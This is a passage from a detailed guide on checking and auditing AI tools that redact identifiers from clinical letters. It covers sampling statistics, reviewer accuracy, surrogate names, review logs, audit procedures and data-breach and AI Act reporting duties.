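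If one letter in a sample of 300 is faulty, the upper limit on the fault rate rises to about 1.6%. Correcting that letter does not lower the limit, and neither does drawing new samples until one is clean. If the true fault rate is 1%, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of being clean, so a hospital that draws ten samples has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean result.

The fault rate per patient can also be higher than the rate per letter. If 1% of letters are faulty and the faults are independent, a patient with 40 letters has a 33% chance of appearing in at least one faulty letter. People with long illnesses are therefore the most likely to be affected, because they have more letters. A hospital that wants to know how many patients are affected should sample patients and read all their letters.

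### What remains after the tool and the reviewer

Case A has two million identifiers, at 20 per letter. If the tool misses 1% of them and reviewers miss 20%, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 4,000 (0.2%) remaining.

This calculation is valid only if reviewers are as good at finding the identifiers the tool missed as they are at finding others. They probably aren't, because some identifiers are hard for both the tool and the reviewers to spot. Suppose 100,000 of the two million identifiers are local shorthand, such as abbreviations for buildings. The tool misses 15,000 of these and 5,000 of the rest. Reviewers miss 60% of shorthand but only 18% of everything else, so their overall miss rate is still about 20%. They would leave 9,000 pieces of shorthand and 900 other identifiers. The total of 9,900 is nearly two and a half times the simple estimate.

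Local shorthand was hard for both language models and trained annotators in the Texas notes that Palacios and colleagues used, so reviewers may miss the same things the tool misses. Review plans should therefore use the share of the tool's misses that reviewers catch. A hospital can measure this share by having reviewers check letters in which somebody has already identified what the tool missed.

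Automated checks can also have the same blind spots as the tool. Rorris and colleagues did not give their final scan the main tool's list of institutions, because the scan would then have failed on the same names.

UCSF's check was much larger but less independent. An outside company, ArcherHall, searched batches of 2 million redacted notes for more than 70 million identifiers taken from the hospital's databases, then reviewed the matches by hand. If a batch is clean, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.5 faulty notes in a million, or fewer than 200 in UCSF's collection of 130 million. But this limit covers only identifiers that the search could recognise. Philter, the redaction tool, also used patients' details from one of those databases, so both the tool and the check could miss a nickname or a neighbour's name that was not in the databases.

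### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Comparing the findings of two reviewers who work independently can give an estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

Suppose two reviewers read the same redacted letters without seeing each other's work. One finds 40 leftover identifiers, the other finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 28 of the second reviewer's 35, or 80%. If the first reviewer also caught 80% of all the leftover identifiers, the total is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap (40 × 35 ÷ 28 = 50). Together the reviewers found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different identifiers, so they probably both missed about three.

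The method assumes that the two reviewers find identifiers independently, so that one is no more likely to find an identifier because the other did. If both tend to miss the same identifiers, the estimate will be too low. For example, if the letters also contained ten bleep numbers that neither reviewer recognised as identifiers, the true total would be 60, but the formula would still give 50. The hospital should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum, although it can be too high if one reviewer concentrates on names and the other on dates, because their lists will then overlap less than chance would predict. The estimate is also unstable when the counts are small. An overlap of 25 instead of 28 would raise it from 50 to 56.

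Having two people read independently takes longer than having the second build on the first person's work. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* compared three arrangements and found that two annotators working one after the other gave the best combination of speed and quality. However, a hospital can't get the estimate this way if the second reviewer sees the first one's marks. It could have reviewers work one after the other on most letters and have both read a few hundred independently.

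### Rare letters and small groups of patients

A hospital can learn very little about a small part of a batch from a random sample of the whole. If 1,000 of the 100,000 letters come from a genetics clinic, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them. If the tool failed on a third of that clinic's letters, the sample would still have about a 37% chance of including none of the failures.

In stratified sampling, reviewers divide the letters into groups, or strata, and read a random sample from each. Suppose a hospital has 95,000 typed letters and 5,000 handwritten ones, and reviewers read 300 of each. They find three faulty typed letters (1%) and 60 faulty handwritten ones (20%). That suggests about 950 faulty typed letters and 1,000 faulty handwritten ones in the whole batch, for an overall rate of 1,950 in 100,000, or about 2%. Pooling the samples would give 63 in 600, or 10.5%, which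 is far too high because handwritten letters make up half the sample but only a twentieth of the batch.

About half of the faulty letters are in a group of 5,000, so the hospital can read the whole group or leave it out of the release.

Useful strata include the clinic, the type of letter, its length, and whether it was scanned. Patient group also matters because some tools miss more names from some naming traditions than from others. If a hospital lacks reliable ethnicity records, it could take a separate sample of patients who needed an interpreter, though this will miss many people with unfamiliar names.

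*Large-scale evaluation of automated clinical note de-identification* describes a random sample of 3,503 notes, stratified across 22 note types, from five million documents at a US children's hospital. For the SHIELD dataset, Posada and colleagues used software that kept choosing notes from under-represented groups, defined by age, sex, race, ethnicity, note type and note length. Selecting notes this way is good for finding different kinds of error, but the share of faulty notes in the resulting collection can't be used to estimate the share in the hospital's records.

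The Japanese audit sampled each type of cancer in proportion to its number of patients and left out types with fewer than 50 verifiable cases. Its clean result therefore provides no evidence about the rarest cancers, where the diagnosis makes a patient easier to identify.

Stratified review matters even more in Case B. If a practice has 10,000 entries and its tool flags 288 but misses ten sensitive ones, a random sample of 300 unflagged entries would contain none of the ten about 73% of the time. The practice should therefore read every document from sources such as social services, the police and domestic abuse services, whether or not the tool flagged it, and use a random sample only for the remaining entries.

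### When to draw a fresh sample

Results from a sample apply only to one version of a tool and one collection of letters. Reviewers should draw a new sample for each new model version, new clinic or newly discovered fault.

Moving a tool to a new setting can reduce its recall for many identifiers besides hospital names. Posada, Datta and Desai (2026), in *TIDE 2.0*, report that the overall recall of their small Stanford model fell from 88% to 77% on notes from a second institution. Recall fell further for phone numbers (from 85% to 56%) and for record numbers and similar codes (from 90% to 64%). Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, report that their Dutch model detected 98.9% of identifying text in notes from the hospital where they had trained it, but 87.0% in notes from a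 general practice.

When Hellemans and colleagues changed only the format of patients' names in a set of synthetic notes, the same model's recall fell by 19.2 percentage points. A new letter template at a familiar clinic could have this effect overnight. Changing the dates in the notes also affected recall, so a tool may get worse over the years without any change to the software or template. A hospital that releases letters every month should therefore review a small sample from each batch, even if nothing seems to have changed.

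Software can detect some changes. Each time Morpheus starts, it processes a fixed test note and compares the result with the expected output. If they differ, it holds every document for review. This catches an unannounced update or a missing component, but not a new type of letter, because the test note stays the same.

After finding a fault, the hospital should search the whole batch for the same pattern, correct it, and then draw a new sample of letters. Reusing the old sample would only show that the tool can now handle the errors people have already found. UCSF, for example, gave ArcherHall a new random set of 2 million notes after each improvement to Philter.

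### Release thresholds

No single fault rate is acceptable everywhere, because the harm depends on who receives the data and whether the hospital can get them back.

For public release, even a clean sample is weak evidence that a dataset is safe. If 3,000 sampled letters are clean, up to 100 of the 100,000 may still expose someone, and nobody can recall them once they are published. A clean sample also can't establish that the dataset is anonymous under the GDPR, which requires the risk of identification to be insignificant for every person in it. A hospital should rarely publish free text on this scale, and might publish tables drawn from the letters instead.

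Official thresholds for public release limit the chance that someone could correctly match a record to a person, using details such as age, sex and country. The European Medicines Agency's guidance on publishing clinical trial reports sets the maximum at 0.09, or about one in 11, and Health Canada uses the same figure. These thresholds don't measure missed identifiers, so a limit of 0.09 does not allow names to remain in 9% of letters. Anyone can identify a patient whose full name is in the text.

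In a controlled research environment, the hospital can accept a higher fault rate because access is limited and it can withdraw a letter. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* reviews the accuracy of redaction together with these protections and the possible harm to patients, and describes the remaining risk as hard to quantify. For case A, a reasonable target might be that no more than 0.1% of letters contain a complete direct identifier. To show that the tool meets this target, reviewers who detect 80% of faulty letters would have to read about 3,750 letters and find no faults, which takes 125 hours at two minutes per letter. No official guidance sets the 0.1% target, so the hospital must defend it as a judgement.

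UCSF set a stricter standard for notes that its own researchers can use without further ethics review. ArcherHall certified the notes only after concluding that no identifiers remained except dates, which the tool had shifted. Hellemans and colleagues report ArcherHall's estimate that the shifted dates left fewer than 0.025% of the 2.75 million patients at risk of re-identification, or at most about 690 people.

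A fault rate is of little use when a hospital discloses a record to one patient, because the release is a single file and the recipient may recognise a relative or neighbour from a remark that contains no name. Someone should therefore read the whole file. At two minutes a page, 200 pages take less than seven hours.

### Replacement names that hide missed ones

"Hiding in plain sight" means using realistic substitutes to disguise the names that a tool missed, but a determined reader can still find some of the real names.

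*A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of two kinds of attack on notes in which invented identifiers replace real ones. In one, people read the altered notes and tried to pick out the remaining real identifiers, but missed about 70% of them. In the other, called a "parrot attack", the attacker imitates the hospital's process by marking everything that looks like an identifier in half of the released notes, training a recogniser on those marks and running it on the other half. If the recogniser misses something that looks like an identifier, the hospital's tool may have missed it too. In a test on 800 notes, this attack exposed 211 of the 310 identifiers that the tool had missed (68%), but the attacker also wrongly picked out 191 invented ones.

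Most replacement systems use the same substitute for a name throughout a letter, which keeps the letter readable but can make a single missed name stand out. If "Joan" appears nine times and "Margaret" once, in sentences that are clearly about the same patient, a reader may guess that Margaret is the real name.

Osborne and colleagues therefore varied the substitutes. At each mention of an identifier, their program is equally likely to keep the previous substitute or choose a new one. They counted a document as leaking if a real identifier appeared more often than the most repeated substitute. In simulations where the redaction tool missed 0.1% of identifiers, the share of leaking documents fell from 27.1% with a constant substitute to 0.1% with varied ones. The advantage shrank as the miss rate rose. These results depend on that definition of a leak, and the researchers did not test the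 method against parrot attacks or language models.

Varied names make it harder for a reader to tell who is who in a letter. The TIDE 2.0 system instead keeps each substitute constant across a patient's notes, so researchers can trace a patient or doctor over time. Its developers did not test whether the substitutes make missed identifiers harder to find.

Language models add another threat, because they can sometimes recognise a person from the rest of the text. Osborne and colleagues tested GPT-3 on short descriptions of 20 celebrities. It identified 72.6% of the original descriptions and none after the researchers had replaced the identifiers, but with a revised prompt it identified 69.4% of the altered descriptions. Most patients are far less famous, but a local news story could make one of them recognisable in the same way. In *SurrogateShield* (2026), a Claude model recovered no original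 details from 100 messages with substitutes. However, the model had to work out details that the software had successfully replaced, which is much harder than spotting a real surname still in the text.

*Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) cites evidence that poor substitutes can help an attacker tell real identifiers from invented ones. Morpheus drew its substitutes from small pools, and some followed English formats in Greek letters, which Rorris and colleagues acknowledge weakened the disguise.

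An invented identity can also match a real person by accident. *Use of “Hidden in Plain Sight” de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data* (Farrow, Wilde and colleagues, 2022) compared substitute details for 169,964 Scottish patients with the details of real patients in the same region. It found 94 possible matches (0.06%), of which 85 involved only sex, date of birth and postcode. A hospital should tell researchers that the names are invented, so nobody attributes a diagnosis to the wrong person.

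In case A, the hospital should count missed identifiers before it adds substitutes, and apply its release threshold to that count. TIDE 2.0 makes this easier by storing the identifiers it finds before changing the text, so a reviewer can compare them with the original letter. Substitutes then give extra protection against any misses the review did not find, but the hospital should not use them to justify a smaller sample.

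## How to record and audit the oversight

A hospital that checked its letters carefully may have to prove it years later to a regulator, a court or a patient whose name it missed. The GDPR's accountability principle puts the burden of proof on the controller. Records made at the time are the best evidence of who checked what. But someone can log a letter as clean without reading it, so an audit needs tests as well as records.

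### Enforcement cases on failed redaction

In the most detailed published case, Ireland's child and family agency, Tusla, released documents containing details that staff should have removed. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Tusla Child and Family Agency* describes three such disclosures. A father received the address of the foster carer looking after his two children. Someone accused of child sexual abuse received the address of the child who had made the complaint, and her mother's phone number. A grandmother received the contact details of a child's foster parents and the location of the child's school.

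Tusla attributed the disclosures to employee error or omission, but the regulator examined how the agency had organised the work. In its decision, the Data Protection Commission (2020) found that Tusla had breached the GDPR's security duty in three respects:

- Its general data protection training, which 85% of staff had completed by November 2018, did not cover how to redact a document.
- It had no written rules for redaction. Such rules should have required a second member of staff to approve sensitive documents before release.
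- It did not test whether its redaction worked, although it ran security tests on its computer systems every quarter. Managers could have reviewed outgoing documents, or staff could have done simulated redaction exercises.

A Dublin court confirmed a fine of €75,000 in November 2020, the Data Protection Commission announced.

In 2016, before the GDPR applied, the ICO fined a GP practice in Hertfordshire £40,000, according to MDDUS's *GP practice fined £40K by ICO* (2016). A man had asked for his son's records, and the practice sent him 62 pages that included contact details for his former partner and her parents. The former partner had expressly warned staff to protect her details.

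In the second case, described in the ICO's *GP surgery reprimanded after excessive medical history of terminally ill patient sent* (2026), an insurer asked Staines Health Group to send five years of a patient's history to the patient for checking. The practice instead sent 23 years of records straight to the insurer. It had no written process for such requests and no regular refresher training.

None of these regulators blamed an AI tool, and there seems to be no published decision about an AI tool that failed to redact health records. Tusla used standard redaction software where possible. The Irish regulator said such software brings risks and opportunities, and left Tusla to decide how far to use it. A hospital that relies on an AI tool should expect the same questions about training, written rules and testing, because the security duty is the same whether a person or a tool does the redacting.

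### The documents an auditor should find

Eight documents cover the period from the decision to use a tool through its latest update. A small practice could fit most of them on a few pages.

| Document | What it proves | Legal or governance source |
|---|---|---|
| Classification memo | Someone decided whether the tool is high-risk for a stated purpose | Article 6 of the AI Act. Only a provider claiming an exemption has to write one |
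| Impact assessment | The organisation considered the risks before it started | Article 35 of the GDPR, and Article 27 of the AI Act for some high-risk tools |
| Oversight plan | Particular people have the job of checking, deciding and stopping the tool | Article 32 of the GDPR, Article 26 of the AI Act for high-risk tools, and DCB0160 in England for case B |
| Local test results | The organisation knew how often the tool failed on its own records | Articles 5(2) and 32 of the GDPR |
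| Training and authority records | Reviewers had learned the task and could overrule the tool | Article 32 of the GDPR, and Articles 4 and 26 of the AI Act |
| Review logs | Who checked which output, and what they changed | Article 5(2) of the GDPR. Articles 12 and 26(6) of the AI Act cover the automatic logs of high-risk tools |
| Release decisions | An authorised person approved the recipient and the terms | Article 5(2) of the GDPR, and HIPAA's Expert Determination in the US |
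| Change records | Someone reassessed the tool after each new version or use | Article 35(11) of the GDPR, Article 25 of the AI Act, and DCB0160 in England for case B |

The dates on these documents matter as much as their contents. If the hospital signed its impact assessment three weeks after the first release, the assessment can't have influenced that release. Test results should also come from the same version of the tool that redacted the letters, because results for version 3.1 are weak evidence of how well version 3.2 worked.

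The classification memo for case A can be short. It might state that the tool prepares text for researchers, has no medical purpose and matches no use in Annex III. It might also name the manager who must approve any other use.

The provider holds some of the evidence. Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, but only authorities have a right to see that documentation. A hospital that wants its auditor to see the provider's test results needs a contract clause that allows it.

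### The review log

A review log has one entry for each document a person checked. In case A, where nobody reads most of the letters, the hospital also needs a simpler list of every released letter, marked "reviewed" or "not reviewed". Otherwise an auditor who finds no log entry for a letter can't tell whether the hospital chose not to review it or lost the entry.

The two completed entries below are invented.

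| Field | What to record | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reference | An internal number and the version of the text | Letter A-048213, text version 2 | Entry B-20871, letter from social services |
| Tool version | Software, settings and word lists | Version 3.2, high-recall setting, October name list | Version 5.1, October term list |
| Output | What the tool did, including nothing | 21 masks, none marked uncertain | No flag |
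| Reviewer | A staff code and role | R07, records clerk | P02, administrator |
| Time | When the reviewer opened and closed the document | 12 November 2026, 10:14:05 to 10:17:50 | 16 November 2026, 09:31:10 to 09:33:40 |
| Action | Each change and its position | Mask added at characters 1,204–1,208 and removed at 2,310–2,318 | Flag added |
| Reason | A code from a fixed list | Miss: relative's surname. Over-redaction: disease name | Miss: third-party information |
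| Second check | Who did it, what they could see and what they found | R12, 13 November, could not see R07's changes, made the same two | G03, GP, 16 November, saw P02's flag and agreed |
| Release decision | The decision, who made it, when and on what terms | M02 held the batch on 12 November and released a corrected one to the secure environment on 26 November | G03 hid the entry from the online view on 16 November |

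The log's entry for the tool version should include any language model's instructions as well as the product name, because changing those instructions can alter the output as much as new software can. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers may also replace it without telling anyone. Running a fixed test letter through the tool every day can reveal such a change, and the log should record the result.

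In the case B entry, the tool had flagged nothing. The administrator read the letter only because the practice reads everything from social services. If the practice logged only its decisions on flagged entries, this miss would not be recorded and the tool would look more accurate than it is.

#### Recording a missed name without storing it again

If reviewers type each missed name into the log, the log becomes a list of the names the tool failed to protect. The case A entry avoids this by recording the type of identifier and its position. Anyone with permission to open the original can look up characters 1,204 to 1,208 and find the surname. The entry must also identify the version of the text, because a new scan of the same letter could shift every position.

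Replacing the name with a hash, a code that software computes from the name, can still expose it, because anyone with a list of common surnames can compute the code for each one and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the computation prevents this and lets the hospital see that the same name went unredacted in 40 letters. But somebody then has to guard the key, and recording the position and type is enough for most purposes.

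Free-text boxes can also let patient names into the audit log. A reviewer in a hurry may write "missed Mrs Field again" as the reason for a correction, so a fixed list of codes is better. Software can leak names too, because some programs copy the text they were processing into an error file when they crash.

Even a log without names needs protection, because a reader could use it to find a surname in any copy that the hospital hasn't yet corrected. The researchers in case A should therefore have no access to it. In case B, log entries about a patient's record are likely to be that patient's personal data, and a formal request for a copy could cover them. If the reason given for a redaction is "neighbour reported suspected abuse", the entry could reveal what the practice hid. It is safer to write "third-party information" and keep any fuller explanation in a restricted part of the record.

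### How long to keep the logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The amended text from Osborne Clarke shows that the Act lists minimum log contents, including who verified each result, only for remote biometric identification. A triage tool could therefore meet Article 12 without recording which nurse changed a patient's triage colour, and the hospital would need its own review log to find out.

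Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep these automatic logs when they are under their control, for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. If the tool runs on the supplier's servers, the hospital may control no logs. Its contract should entitle it to a copy, or its auditor will depend on the supplier's goodwill.

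The six-month rule applies only to high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover case A and probably doesn't cover case B. Where it doesn't apply, the GDPR allows the hospital to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for their purpose, so the hospital has to choose a retention period and justify it.

Six months would often be too short a time to keep log entries. Tusla discovered its three disclosures 6, 96 and 116 days after they happened. Researchers may use the letters in case A for years, and a patient could recognise a detail in a published paper long after the release. The hospital could reasonably keep full entries while the researchers have the letters and for a fixed period afterwards to allow for complaints, then delete everything except totals for each type of error, clinic and tool version. It could delete individual reviewers' timings much earlier, for instance after each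 yearly audit, because they are personal data about staff.

Each country sets its own retention rules for health records, usually requiring them to be kept for many years. These rules apply to the patient's record, which doesn't normally include the technical log of a redaction run. In case B, however, the practice should keep the reason for hiding an entry with that entry for as long as it stays hidden, because a later GP needs to know the reason to decide whether to unhide it.

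Records should not be kept indefinitely. In September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Ireland's Health Service Executive €645,000 over paper records in two former hospitals that intruders had entered. According to the Westmeath Examiner's *HSE fined €645,000 over data breach affecting Westmeath hospital*, the faults included "personal data being retained for excessive periods". Deletion should stop only when somebody reports a miss, because the relevant logs then become evidence that a routine clean-up could destroy.

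### An audit in six steps

The Tusla decision is the clearest official support for testing redaction, but it only suggests managerial review and simulated exercises. The procedure below goes further and works for both cases with small changes.

1. **Check the design.** The auditor reads the eight documents and does the arithmetic. If the oversight plan has two clerks reading 400 letters a day each, at two minutes a letter, each clerk needs more than 13 hours a day. The plan fails before anyone opens a letter.

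2. **Trace released files back to their reviews.** The auditor picks 50 files at random from the researchers' copy and looks for the matching log entries and release decisions. Starting from the log would not work, because a file that bypassed the process has no entry there. Counting helps too. If the researchers have 100,000 letters and the log has release decisions for 99,940, another 60 letters got out some other way. The auditor should also pick some letters that the log lists as withheld and confirm that the researchers don't have them.

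3. **Re-review a blind sample.** People who took no part in the original review read a random set of letters without seeing the tool's marks or the first reviewer's corrections. The auditor then compares the two results. In case B, the sample must include entries that nobody flagged.

4. **Plant known identifiers.** The auditor adds fictitious details to copies of letters after the tool has processed them, so that only the reviewer can catch them. The details should include local shorthand and nicknames as well as full names. If reviewers catch 45 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%, so a small test can't distinguish a good team from a mediocre one. Before closing the test, the auditor removes every planted letter and searches the technical logs for the fictitious names. Finding one there means that the software is storing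 text it shouldn't.

5. **Test the stop procedure.** On an ordinary working day, the auditor asks whoever is on duty to stop the tool and measures how long it takes. A data manager who has to telephone the supplier for a password does not have a working stop button. The auditor also checks where half-processed letters went and, in case B, whether new entries stayed hidden while the tool was off. The practice should know roughly when to expect the test, so that urgent documents don't get stuck.

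6. **Interview the reviewers.** Useful questions include when they last overruled the tool, what happened after they last reported a problem, and whether they have ever refused a batch. Managers should not be in the room. If a clerk describes correcting the same phone number every week and the log contains no such corrections, then either the log is incomplete or the clerk is fixing errors outside the system.

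The blind sample and the planted identifiers should come before the interviews, because reviewers who have just discussed their habits with an auditor will probably read more carefully for a while. The auditor can do the other steps in any order.

### What override rates and review times can show

An override rate is the share of the tool's outputs that reviewers change. Managers like it because they can calculate it from the log without collecting more data, but it depends on both how often the tool makes mistakes and how carefully reviewers check its outputs.

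Suppose a reviewer in case A checks 500 letters and changes nothing. If the auditor has confirmed that the log records changes properly, either the tool made no errors in those letters or the reviewer failed to notice them. The tool's test results help the auditor decide which. With 20 identifiers per letter and 99% recall, 500 letters should contain about 100 missed identifiers, so a reviewer who corrected none was almost certainly not reading. But if the hospital counts only complete names and addresses, and the tool misses one per thousand letters, there is about a 61% chance that 500 letters contain no misses. Zero changes would then be unsurprising, and the auditor would need planted identifiers or a blind re-review to find out whether the reviewer was paying attention.

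The same reasoning applies to needless flags in case B. If the tool's precision is 31%, an administrator who rejects none of its flags is hiding a lot of ordinary medical information from patients.

High override rates are just as ambiguous, since they can come from a bad tool, an over-cautious reviewer or a policy that people interpret differently. Counting added and removed masks separately gives some idea of the cause. If one clerk removes ten times as many masks as a colleague, the auditor should first check whether they read similar letters, because a clerk who handles all the neurology letters will often have to restore "Parkinson" after the tool masks it as a name.

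If the override rate falls from 8% to 2% over six months, the supplier may have improved the tool, or the reviewers may have come to trust it too much. If reviewers still catch the same share of planted identifiers, that supports the first explanation.

Review times can rule out careful reading but can't prove that it took place. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 600-word letter takes two and a half minutes, so a reviewer who closes it after 15 seconds has not read it all. If the letter stays open for four minutes, the reviewer may have read every word or spent part of that time on something else. An average hides very short reviews, so the auditor should check what share of reviews are very short and whether that share rises towards the end of a shift.

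Once reviewers know that managers judge them on review times, some will leave letters open longer without reading more. Managers should tell reviewers what the log records and use the times to set workloads. Planted identifiers are a fairer way to judge individuals, because they measure whether the person finds errors.

### From a discovered miss to a corrected process

In case A, a researcher tells the hospital that a letter still contains a patient's surname and village. Nobody at the hospital had read the letter, because it was not in the sample.

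#### Containment

The hospital withdraws the letter, blocks downloads from the secure environment and checks who has opened the file. It preserves the logs, then searches the other letters for the same pattern. If a copy has left the environment, the hospital asks each recipient to delete it and confirm the deletion in writing.

Protecting the people affected sometimes takes more work than retrieving the data. After the second disclosure, Tusla contacted the people affected, the police and the local council about security, alternative housing and support at school. A practice in case B that has shown a safeguarding letter to an abuser should warn the person at risk before it works on the software.

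#### The data protection breach

The 72 hours for reporting a personal data breach include weekends, so if the researcher's message makes the breach clear, the hospital has until about 10:00 on Sunday. Tusla learned of its third disclosure on a Thursday and completed the regulator's form on Friday, but didn't submit it until the following Tuesday. The Data Protection Commission found no justification for the delay and treated it as a separate infringement.

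The hospital next assesses the risk to the people involved by considering what the letter reveals, who has seen it, and whether those who saw it could use or spread the information. If two researchers under contract have seen one surname in a secure environment and confirm that they kept no copy, the hospital might reasonably conclude that a risk is unlikely. It then doesn't have to notify the regulator, but under Article 33(5) it must still document the breach, its effects and the response. If the letter also reveals that the patient is hiding from a former partner, and a copy has left the environment, the risk is high. The hospital must then notify the regulator and, under Article 34, tell the patient without undue delay.

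A first notification can be incomplete. The hospital can report one letter on Friday and add on Tuesday that the search found 37 more. Fear of self-incrimination is a poor reason to wait, because the Irish regulator held in the Tusla case that notifying a breach does not in itself admit an infringement. The regulator looked at whether Tusla's security measures had been appropriate at the time.

These rules may become looser. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require notification only for breaches likely to put people at high risk. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026. That position would also lengthen deadlines and revisit which breaches organisations must report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026).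 White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they also want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the 72-hour deadline still applies.

#### The AI Act's serious-incident rules

Case A needs no report under the AI Act, because the tool is not high-risk. A redaction module that feeds a ranking for home care could be different. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death, serious harm to health, and infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right, so a leaked name could qualify. But if the hospital and provider took all appropriate measures, a breach may not be an infringement, and then it would not be reportable on this ground. Over-redaction could also cause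 a serious incident if it removed a diagnosis and the patient was seriously harmed by going without care.

A hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Article 73 requires the provider to report the incident as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The first report may be incomplete.

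The provider must tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The hospital should therefore save the version and settings in use before anyone installs a fix. If the tool is a medical device, such as one that applies heart-failure labels, the AI Act report covers only infringements of fundamental rights, and harm to patients is reported through the system for medical devices.

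The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 in September 2025. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the guidance also covers the overlap with other reporting duties. The firm expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none seems to have appeared. The July amendment has since postponed the high-risk rules, so there will probably be little to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

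#### Correcting the process

The hospital now has to find out why the tool missed the surname. Suppose it was "Field", which the tool had treated as an ordinary word. Having the tool check each letter against the patient's own details in the hospital database would be a better correction than adding "Field" to a list, which would fix only one name. The hospital would then rerun the tool on all 100,000 letters and draw a new sample. The data manager records the change, the DPO checks whether the impact assessment still holds, and the auditor adds fictitious surnames that are also ordinary words to the next planted test.

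A review of a mistake should cover the process as well as the person who made it. Staines Health Group gave the staff member responsible a warning and six months of supervision, and it also wrote a procedure, added training and introduced a sign-off sheet. The lessons that the ICO drew for other organisations were all about process: written procedures, regular training and a quality check before sending data out. In case A there may be no individual to blame, since the hospital had decided not to read that letter. The release record should show who accepted the risk of leaving it unread and what they had learned from the sample.

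### Standards for management, oversight and logging

A hospital can borrow much of this structure from international standards, although several are still drafts.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system for AI | Published in 2023 and since adopted as a European standard |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Assessing the impact of an AI system | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft from November 2025 |
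| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Final draft in June 2026 |
| EN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Draft from May 2026 |

ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its own performance. It suits organisations of any size that provide or use AI, according to SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian standards body's entry for the European edition. Independent bodies can certify organisations against it. A certificate shows that a supplier has a management system, but not how many surnames the supplier's tool misses or whether the hospital's clerks catch them. European adoption of the standard doesn't give a presumption of compliance with the AI Act unless the Official Journal lists it.

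The law firm CMS describes ISO/IEC 42005:2025, a newer standard for impact assessments, as comprehensive guidance. The standard could help a hospital structure its assessment, but the GDPR still determines what a data protection impact assessment must contain.

The document closest to the subject is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 42105. It covers human control and monitoring of AI systems in all types of organisation, so it may be more useful to a hospital than the European oversight standard, which is mainly for providers. The German enquiry on the ISO/IEC draft closed on 16 February 2026, and no final version seems to have followed. An auditor could draw good questions from it but could not certify against it, because it is guidance and sets no requirements.

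The two logging standards complement each other. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that neither was final. According to VDE, the European draft covers which events a provider should log for the deployer's monitoring and what the instructions for use should explain about the logs. A hospital buying a high-risk tool before the European standard is final can ask for this logging and explanation in its contract. It should also ask for reviewers' overrides to be logged, because Article 12 doesn't expressly require that.
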